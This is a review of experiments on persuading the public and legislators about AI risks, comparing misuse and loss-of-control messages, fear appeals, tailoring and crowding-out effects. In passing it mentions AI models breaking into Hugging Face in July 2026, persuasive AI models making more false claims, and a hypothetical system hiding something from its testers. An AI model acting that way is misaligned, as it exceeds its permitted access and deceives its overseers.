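A tailored campaign can look strong or weak depending on what it is compared with. In Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), *Does Microtargeting Work?*, an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election, the control group saw one of five advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen at random. With the two messages in the table, choosing at random would add 5.5 points. Tailoring would beat that by 1.7 points, but it would beat the better message by only 0.4.

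### Political experiments that used the harder test

Microtargeting means using data about individuals to decide which political message each one sees. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a 2023 study in which Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested it against the best single message. They first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about a US immigration bill or universal basic income, and used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new people the advertisement the model chose, the one that had done best overall, or one picked at random. A control group saw only basic information.

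Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding more characteristics didn't help. The 70% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 2 points to 3.4. The benefit also differed a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. The researchers used data from thousands of people to work out which advertisement suited whom, whereas a campaigner who chooses which AI danger to raise with a legislator is usually guessing.

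In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, then the strongest public AI model, write arguments of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some people received an argument tailored to their own age, party, religion or other traits, some received one tailored to traits they didn't have, and some received a generic one. Compared with people who read nothing, support was 4.8 points higher among those who read correctly tailored arguments, 3.1 points higher among those who read wrongly tailored ones and 6.2 points higher among those who read generic ones. GPT-4 could therefore persuade people without knowing anything about them. The difference between the correctly tailored and generic arguments could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring makes arguments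 less persuasive.

GPT-4 may have tailored the messages badly, for example by relying on stereotypes. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that the result doesn't rule out more effective personalisation, which might need richer data. They had given GPT-4 readers' demographic and political traits, but no information about what those readers feared.

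Tailoring to personality has had more success. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the style suited their personality. It estimates that a good match, instead of a typical mismatch, would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that personality-matched advertisements kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. But the 2024 study relied on ratings, and people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds.

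*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for customised messages or interactive conversations over a single generic message, even though conversation gives a speaker more chances to adapt. Most of the AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. A much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, covered almost 77,000 participants and 707 political issues. Each participant had one short conversation with an AI model, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. Personalisation mattered less than the model's training and the strategy in its instructions. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, but they also got more of those claims wrong. A human campaigner who copied them would risk losing credibility, just like one who exaggerates the evidence on bioweapons.

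*Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment on climate policy in which people chose between pairs of messages whose parts varied at random. The researchers combined the most popular parts into one generic message, which raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52% in a new sample. Messages built for each individual did better than the generic one only among people who already favoured climate action.

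The most effective message opened with the benefits for energy security, so appealing to a familiar concern worked without tailoring. A message about AI misuse could work the same way if most people fear terrorism.

### Why campaigners should distrust their guesses

Choosing the best single message is also difficult. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 of their own advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents in 2018 and 2020. The archive was complete, so the analysis avoided the usual problem that successful experiments are more likely to be published.

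Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories about what makes advertising persuasive did little to predict which. Anger, new facts and high production values had no consistent advantage, and whether a politician delivered the message did not consistently matter.

Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that campaigners misjudge advertisements partly because they tend to be younger, more political and more progressive than the voters they want to reach, and find it hard to set aside their own reactions. People who work on AI safety may have the same difficulty. After years of thinking about loss of control, they may find the argument obvious, or may have seen so many people reject it that they underestimate how well a new listener will respond.

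This unpredictability also makes experiments on AI messages harder to interpret. If researchers compare one text about bioweapons with one about loss of control, the more persuasive text may just be better written. They would need several texts about each danger to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the wording.

### Fear and the remedy

Messages about bioweapons and extinction are both meant to frighten. An influential account of how people respond to such messages is the extended parallel process model, published by the communication researcher Kim Witte in 1992. According to the model, listeners first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they consider whether the recommended remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding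 the subject or dismissing the warning.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the average person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message assured people that they could do something that would help, described a severe danger to which they were vulnerable, or recommended an action they had to take only once.

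The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. This counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' stronger claim about AI, that reminders of death put listeners on the defensive. A frightening message is likely to be weaker if it offers no remedy, but this evidence gives little reason to expect it to do harm.

These findings suggest that a typical message about AI and bioweapons would probably work better than a typical message about extinction. The bioweapons message describes a severe danger with obvious remedies, such as filtering dangerous requests and screening DNA orders. The extinction message describes an even worse danger, but listeners may doubt that it is real and may not hear of any way to prevent it. A new law may seem pointless to them if they are told that AI will soon outwit everyone.

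Much of this disadvantage comes from the lack of a remedy, which a speaker can supply. A speaker warning about loss of control could propose licences for training very capable models and explain how inspectors would enforce them. Conversely, a bioweapons message loses its advantage if the speaker claims that any amateur can already make a plague with a downloaded model, because the listener may conclude that it is too late for filters. A fair experiment would present each danger with and without a remedy. One experiment on AI messages has made a related comparison, between fear and hope.

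Most people also can't carry out a remedy for AI risks themselves, the way a smoker can quit after reading a frightening leaflet. A voter who reads about bioweapons can't screen DNA orders, and so has to believe both that a law would work and that supporting it could help it pass. Asking for one letter about a particular bill at least gives the voter something to do, and it fits the finding about one-off actions. The wording of the request also matters. Petrova (2026) reports on a synthesis of research in which forceful language about what people must do made them feel their freedom was threatened, which made them harder to persuade.

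Fear-appeal researchers typically judge a message by whether people accept the action it recommends. By that measure, a bioweapons message that recommends filters could succeed without increasing support for limits on training.

### How far these results apply to AI

Most of this research concerns health, consumer products or party politics, where listeners already have views. Smokers have usually heard that smoking is dangerous, and American voters usually know which party they prefer. Many people have thought much less about AI escaping human control. Because their opinions are less settled, a single message might change them more, but the change might also disappear when they hear the other side. Researchers may also find it harder to work out which messages match these listeners' motivations. They know roughly which values appeal to conservatives, but knowing that somebody fears terrorism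 may not help them much in predicting how that person will respond to a warning about AI.

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who saw a short message and answered questions soon afterwards. A legislator, by contrast, may meet the same adviser several times, ask questions and then hear from an industry lobbyist. The adviser can ask what the legislator cares about, which removes some of the guesswork that made tailoring unreliable in the experiments. But the legislator also has to answer to colleagues and voters, whose fears may be quite different.

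The stepped message is the hardest to judge from this evidence, because these experiments mostly tested whether a tailored argument won support for the policy it addressed, not whether it prepared listeners for a second argument. The closest research on other subjects is about climate change. Psychologists there have studied whether worrying about one danger makes people worry less about others.

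## Experiments on whether AI warnings change belief and support for regulation

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on warnings about AI than on messages about smoking or immigration, and most of the AI experiments are small. In several, people became more worried after reading or hearing a warning. In one with 1,200 Americans, people who read a warning also supported a regulator more than a control group did. But no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a misuse message or a loss-of-control message and then compared their support for regulation.

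### Fear, hope and a regulator for AI

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors used them or because the systems got out of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article concentrated on promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

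The fear article raised people's sense of danger the most. Roniger asked participants to rate the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The mixed article came second and the hope article third.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulates AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Support was higher after all three articles than in the control group. It was highest after the hope article, although the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Readers of the hope article found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. This fits the finding from other topics that frightening messages persuade better when they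 come with a remedy.

The fear article produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support the pause. A campaigner who wants a regulator might therefore choose a different article from a campaigner who wants a pause, even though both articles describe the same dangers.

In a later comment, Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. A more alarming message may do little to raise their support. If they object to government agencies, a speaker has to address that objection whichever danger the message describes.

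Roniger wrote the articles herself and acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion. Because she used only one article of each kind, the hope article may simply have been better written. Her explanation of why the articles worked is less certain than the comparison between them, because she could not randomly assign feelings as she did articles. People who felt afraid may already have been more inclined to favour regulation. She urges caution in interpreting the results, partly because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

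Every article described both dangers, so the experiment cannot show which one raised support for the regulator. Some readers may have been thinking of terrorists and others of AI systems escaping human control, and an agency like the FDA would make sense to both groups. The experiment does show that a message can include loss of control and still raise support for regulation.

### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

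AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested separate arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a second estimate. The researchers introduced one argument, a control, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

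In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. Even the direction of this change is uncertain, because in a sample of 500, the 5-point gap between those who raised their estimate and those who lowered it has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Grace and Young noticed that arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates most, followed by arguments about dangerous new agents. The table sorts these six arguments by the danger each is closest to, using the summaries in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

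| Argument | Main claim | Closest danger | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI could empower some people to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | Misuse | Top three |
| Catastrophic tools | AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them | Misuse | Top three |
| Speed | Events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | Loss of control | Top three |
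| Second species | AI could dominate people as people dominate other animals | Loss of control | Next three |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Very capable AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Loss of control | Next three |
| Inferiority | People could hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Loss of control | Next three |

These results give only limited support to misuse messages. Both arguments about people with dangerous powers are near the top, but the argument about speed did well too, and it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. The summary of "catastrophic tools" mentions no terrorist or pathogen, so it lacks the familiar details that are supposed to make a misuse message persuasive.

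The argument about "powerful black boxes" was among the least effective at raising estimates. The slogan that AI is "grown, not built" makes much the same point. Even if the slogan isn't frightening by itself, it may still help answer a listener who thinks an engineer programmed everything.

### How much the ranking can show

With 500 people split across eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. If 20% of them raised their estimates, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 45), or about 6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 32%.

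The margin of error for the difference between two arguments is about 17 points, because it combines the uncertainty in both results. If 28% of readers moved upward after one argument and 14% after another, the first would look twice as effective, but the 14-point difference could still be due to chance.

A ranking of eleven arguments is especially likely to mislead, because some will do well by luck. If all eleven had the same true effect, with 20% of readers moving upward, the best and worst would still typically differ by about 19 percentage points. Combining the top three arguments and comparing them with the next three gives about 135 readers in each group, but a difference of less than about 10 points could still be chance. Choosing the groups after seeing the results also makes a false pattern more likely.

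The control argument, which was about music, is another reason for doubt. It was the third worst at raising estimates of catastrophe but the third best when people rated how compelling the arguments were. If an argument about music can seem as compelling as one about extinction, the ratings are probably a poor measure of how well people followed the reasoning. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate of catastrophe from 26% to zero.

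People gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons that showed ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number. They changed their answers more often with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice, so some of the apparent persuasion may have been imprecise clicking.

Misuse and loss-of-control arguments could still differ fairly widely in how well they work, but because of these problems, a poll of this size might miss the difference or rank the arguments in the wrong order.

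### Counterarguments and expert opinion

In the first AI Impacts poll, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. Because they compared different rounds rather than random groups within one round, something else may also have changed. The result still matters to campaigners, because a legislator who hears a warning about AI will probably also hear a rebuttal from industry.

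Rebuttal might weaken one kind of message more than the other. A biologist could tell the legislator that making a pathogen takes laboratory skill, while an engineer could say that developers can always switch a system off. The message that does better at first might therefore do worse a week later. The AI Impacts poll that included counterarguments spread 40 people over many arguments, so it cannot show which kind withstands rebuttal better.

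The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that many participants may have learned from it that experts were less worried than they were themselves. The text mentioned that experts put a chance of, for example, 5% on human extinction, while participants in the poll had an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. If so, a speaker can cite distinguished people who are concerned about extinction but should be careful about quoting their numbers. The statement that ControlAI's adviser showed parliamentarians contained no probability.

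### A blunt warning at Harvard

Nate Soares, who urges people to say openly that they fear extinction, tried this approach at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, summarising the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before taking questions.

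Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 people gave to the same survey before and after a public event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

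People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to establish a trend.

This is some evidence against the idea that a blunt warning puts newcomers off. But these newcomers had chosen to attend an event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and people who find such warnings ridiculous probably stayed away. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll.

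The event had no control group either. Some people may have raised their estimates because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who completed both. Kestin and Soares, who acknowledge most of these limitations, were also the event's moderator and speaker.

The rise at Harvard was much larger than the one in AI Impacts' main poll, even though the Harvard audience heard objections, possibly because Soares could reply to each one, while the AI Impacts participants read counterarguments without an answer. This is only a guess, because the audiences and the time they spent on the subject were so different. A commenter on the AI Impacts polls proposed testing it directly by putting a response after each counterargument.

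After the event, 85% of respondents strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, up from 73%. The survey had no questions about laws, so this increase doesn't show that anyone became more willing to support licences or limits on training. No other audience spent an hour with a bioweapons specialist, so nobody knows whether a talk on misuse would have had a larger effect.

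### Different ways to explain loss of control

The result of comparing misuse with loss of control could depend on how the speaker explains loss of control. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts, chosen at random. One reported experts' concerns, and one explained how AI systems take their goals literally and seek resources to achieve them. Another used an analogy for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the last told a story in which people gradually lose control.

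The story did best, averaging 1.88 on Wilson's scale for increased concern and 2.04 for increased support for federal regulation. The explanation of literal goals did worst, averaging 1.24 and 1.60. Neither set of differences was statistically significant, since only about 25 people read each text. If a larger study confirmed the pattern, experiments that used only the abstract explanation to represent loss of control would understate how persuasive the subject is.

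Wilson's main result is that 79% of readers said the text had made them more concerned and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of regulation. These figures are much higher than the 20% who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' main poll, but the two studies used different texts and methods. Wilson asked people how the reading had affected them, and people who have just read a warning may say out of politeness that it had an effect. Twenty of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and family. Wilson also had no control group to show how people would have answered after reading about something else.

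Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a better measure with a more specialised audience. Field asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements before and after reading a randomly chosen text. The texts included a discussion of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid account of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The baseline text was a magazine article about a technique for blocking malicious use of AI.

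The readings happened to include one text about alignment and one about a safeguard against misuse. Field found a slight trend towards greater concern after the readings but no significant differences between them. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing, so there is no sign that it put them off.

However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If half of the readers of one text agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. Field suggests that experts' opinions changed little because they are part of stable worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. That may be true, but a study this small could have missed substantial changes. It also had no questions about regulation, and people who write machine-learning papers may react very differently from police officers or legislators.

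### Whether more detail makes a danger more worrying

Campaigners often assume that people would worry more about a danger if they understood it better. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports a test of this assumption by the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI. About half saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples.

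The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could be chance. Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail is unlikely to change their minds much. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a study with about 200 people in each group can miss a small effect. Participants also read about all 16 problems in a row, so the result may not apply to someone who hears a careful explanation of one.

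In a larger experiment, researchers gave 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, and others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both kinds increased concern, but the stories about one victim increased it slightly more, apparently because people found them more vivid.

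The most compelling story in that experiment, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was invented, while most of the others came from news reports. A message about people misusing AI to make weapons can therefore be effective even without a real attack to describe. None of the risks the researchers have described from the study involved a system escaping human control, but a speaker could tell that story through one person too, such as an engineer who discovers that a system has hidden something from its testers.

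The Clearer Thinking results also show why the choice of misuse message matters. People worried most about misinformation, followed by scams and manipulation. Superintelligence came 13th out of 16, although people's gradual loss of decisions to AI came seventh. Bioweapons were not on the list, so even if a warning about scams worked better than one about superintelligence, a warning about an engineered pandemic might not.

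People who worried more about one AI problem tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation between worries was 0.48, where 1 would mean that they always rose in step. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some of this may reflect survey habits, since a person who tends to choose high numbers will do so for every question. But if the pattern is real, many listeners are either worried about AI in general or not very worried at all, rather than having one particular fear that a speaker needs to discover.

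Political outlook didn't help predict a person's overall level of concern either. More conservative people were slightly less worried about inequality and about bias and discrimination, but outlook had no clear relationship with the other 14 concerns. These results give campaigners no support for assuming that conservatives fear weapons and progressives fear runaway machines.

### Comparisons with good news about AI

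Some experiments compare a warning with a positive message, which makes the warning's own effect hard to isolate. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 study, tested a "social progress" frame against a "Pandora's box" frame in a nationally representative survey. People who saw the progress frame were more supportive of AI than those who saw the Pandora's box frame. The progress frame may have raised support, the Pandora's box frame may have lowered it, or both may have happened.

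The Pandora's box frame suggests a release that people cannot undo, so it is closer to a warning about loss of control than to one about crime. But the experiment compared it with optimism about AI, not with a warning about misuse. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, while others saw virtual assistants, personal robots or no picture. The pictures made no difference to opinions. This is some reassurance for speakers who worry that any hint of science fiction will ruin a warning, although a picture beside a text is a weaker reminder of science fiction than a speaker who sounds like a film character.

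A message about a familiar harm can change support for regulation without mentioning catastrophe. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, researchers described AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad. The negative message increased support for regulation and the positive one reduced it. Researchers studying AI warnings therefore need to test whether a message about bioweapons or loss of control has any effect that a message about electricity use would not.

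### The missing experiment

An experiment to answer the question about misuse and loss of control would need at least four groups. One would read a misuse message, one a loss-of-control message, one a stepped message, and one something unrelated to AI. Researchers would have to assign people to the groups at random and write several versions of each message.

The messages should have the same length, messenger and tone, and describe harm on a similar scale. Half of the versions of each message should include a remedy.

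The examples in each message also need to be equally good. The AI Impacts polls, the Harvard survey and the other tests of loss-of-control messages came before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a description of the incident made catastrophic risks more plausible to participants in focus groups that summer, though these were not randomised experiments. A new experiment should use that incident or an equally concrete one, alongside a real case of criminals using AI.

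To test tailoring, researchers should ask people what they fear before showing them a message. Afterwards, they should ask separately about support for filters, DNA screening, tests before release and limits on training very capable models, because a message may increase support for one rule but not another.

Researchers also need to know whether people believe in each danger. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) contains questions that would suit measuring belief in loss of control, such as whether people may find AI systems harder to override as the systems become more advanced. Participants are instructed to consider only the system's behaviour, not its developers' intentions, which helps to separate the two dangers.

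The sample would have to be large. Suppose about half of the public supports a policy and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two messages. The usual formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05², or about 1,570 people per message, so four groups would need about 6,300 people in total. Detecting a 3-point difference, which may be more realistic for a short text, would take about 4,360 people per group.

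Testing whether tailoring works takes even more people. Suppose half of the participants mainly fear terrorism. Researchers would have to compare the difference between the two messages' effects among those people with the same difference among everyone else. Detecting a 5-point gap between these differences would take about four times as many people for each message, or roughly 12,500 across two messages. Asking about support before and after the message could reduce these numbers, though people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

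Experiments on this scale are expensive but possible. FrameWorks Institute's survey experiments had more than the 6,300 participants needed for four groups. Ranking studies, such as the one in which Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 people to compare messages, are cheaper, but a person can prefer one message to another without changing their opinion about any law.

A single survey would still measure only the first reaction. Researchers could show half of each group a rebuttal from an AI company, then contact everyone again a month later. They could also invite participants to send their representative a letter about one of the policies, and count how many do.

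## Experiments on whether one danger or remedy crowds out another

Even if a message about AI misuse wins support, listeners who start to fear terrorists might worry less about AI escaping human control, and those who hear about filters might decide that nothing more needs doing. No published experiment seems to have tested either possibility with a message about AI misuse. The closest one tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. Psychologists have studied both effects more closely on other subjects, mainly climate change.

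### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics say talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased algorithms and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

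Participants saw five news headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style wouldn't differ between groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be.

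The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests, and a dash means the article reports no such effect.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause existential harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
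| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The one sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. In the June experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

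In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that people can debate distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones. A commentary on the paper, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, treats the finding as an example of a general rule.

The experiments don't establish that rule, because they tested only whether reading about existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms. Most participants already took the immediate harms seriously, and people may be more likely to stay concerned about a familiar danger than an unfamiliar one. A campaigner who talks about terrorists needs to know whether raising a familiar danger makes people less concerned about loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help, because the people who read about immediate harms also rated existential ones. The article plots those ratings but gives effect sizes only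 for the existential-risk headlines. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the missing effect sizes, but they would apply to harms such as bias and misinformation, not bioweapons.

The published effects are also on beliefs, not on choices between policies. Someone can rate two dangers equally highly and still prefer a law against only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi's earlier surveys included questions about AI policies and a petition, but the article's analysis is mainly of capability, likelihood and impact. Participants saw the headlines only once, so the experiments cannot show what months of one-sided news coverage would do. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that institutions might be distracted even if individuals are not, because regulators and funders have to decide where to spend their time and money.

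### Whether people run out of worry

Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so that becoming more worried about one risk leaves them less worried about others. Weber (2006) warned that vivid messages about climate change might have this side effect. She described a study in which Argentine farmers made planting decisions and rated their worries in two scenarios. When the second scenario included a forecast of bad weather, the farmers became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political risk had not changed.

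Weber's other example is closer to the AI case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Americans worried more about terrorism and seemed to worry less about the environment and civil liberties. If fear of terrorism can reduce other worries, a message about terrorists using AI might reduce concern about losing control of AI. But so much else changed after the attacks that this example is only suggestive.

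The Covid pandemic provided a better test, because it suddenly gave people in many countries a new worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers, who included Weber, concluded that attention may be finite but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. People who worried more about Covid were also more supportive of climate policies, perhaps because some people worry more in general.

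British evidence supports the same conclusion. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (2021) reports on 1,858 people surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Their concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and they considered it a bigger threat than Covid. According to The Psychologist, researchers also examined about 124 million UK tweets and found that people were tweeting less about climate change.

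If people respond to AI in the same way, a message about misuse would not reduce their existing worries about loss of control. The Clearer Thinking survey fits this prediction, since people who worried more about one AI problem tended to worry more about the others. Among the Argentine farmers, by contrast, those who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (a correlation of about −0.5).

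Less attention to loss of control over AI could still do damage, because many listeners have never heard a careful explanation of it. Most people had heard about climate change for years before Covid, so they could stay worried about it without reading anything new. But if a legislator's only meeting about AI is spent entirely on bioweapons, that legislator may leave with no worry about loss of control.

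### When a mild remedy displaces a strong one

People might also lose interest in a demanding policy once they hear of an easier one. In 2019 researchers published six experiments on this, most of them about climate change. The demanding policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The easier one would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. This is a nudge, a measure that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives.

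In the first experiment, 70% of people supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both.

| Strong policy and participants | Support when it came alone or first | Support when the nudge was also on offer or came first |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, with its costs spelled out (online participants) | 45% | 26% |
| The same tax, but with an unrelated nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
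| Carbon tax, with less said about costs (online participants) | 61% | 43% |
| Higher social security contributions, with a pensions nudge | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax (graduates of a public policy school) | 76% | 59% |

More than half of those graduates had influenced public policy in their jobs, so expertise did not prevent the effect. The effect was less clear in an experiment with 800 people. Support for the tax was about 8 points lower with the nudge, but the difference could have been due to chance.

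The researchers suspected that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Participants generally thought, wrongly, that it would cut pollution at least as much as the tax, so the researchers tried correcting this mistake in the last experiment. Support for the tax was 60% among people who considered the nudge first, but 72% among those who also learned that the nudge would only slightly reduce total emissions. Telling people that the revenue could be used to lower other taxes worked about as well, raising support to 73%. Neither piece of information significantly changed support for the nudge, which stayed at around 80%.

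For AI, filters on dangerous requests could be the equivalent of the nudge, and limits on training the equivalent of the tax. Filters would not burden most listeners, while limits on training might delay products they want. A speaker who praises filters first might therefore lose support for limits. If the correction also works for AI, the speaker could avoid this by explaining that filters would do little about a system acting on an unintended aim. That explanation would not necessarily make filters less popular.

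A nudge crowded out support for the carbon tax only when both addressed the same problem; a nudge about pensions did not. Filters address misuse and limits on training address loss of control, so a listener who clearly distinguishes the two dangers might treat a filter as irrelevant to limits. A listener who thinks of both as "AI safety" might feel that the filter has dealt with part of a single problem. This is a possible drawback of presenting the two dangers as one, as Richard Ngo recommends.

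### When companies act first

Many filters are voluntary measures by AI companies, so research on corporate pledges is a closer comparison than research on government nudges. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was largest when every company in an industry joined.

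Later experiments found much less crowding out. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes two studies with more than 2,800 Americans. Telling people about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a bottle deposit law. Telling them about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from certain insecticides raised support for regulating those insecticides by about 3 points out of 100.

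The Walmart study suggests why the overall effect was so small. People who read about the company's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with lower support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with higher support. Kim and colleagues then repeated the test in which a whole industry takes action. They found no significant crowding out in the full sample, but support fell by less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information.

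News of a working filter could likewise reassure some listeners and persuade others that regulation is practical. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which people imagined working at a company whose most advanced model had subjective experiences. Only 21% of the public supported the company's project when told it had no safeguards against the model suffering, compared with 48% when told it did. Safeguards can evidently make people more comfortable with an AI project, but the experiment didn't measure whether they also wanted fewer laws. Preventing an AI from suffering is also a very different aim from stopping terrorists.

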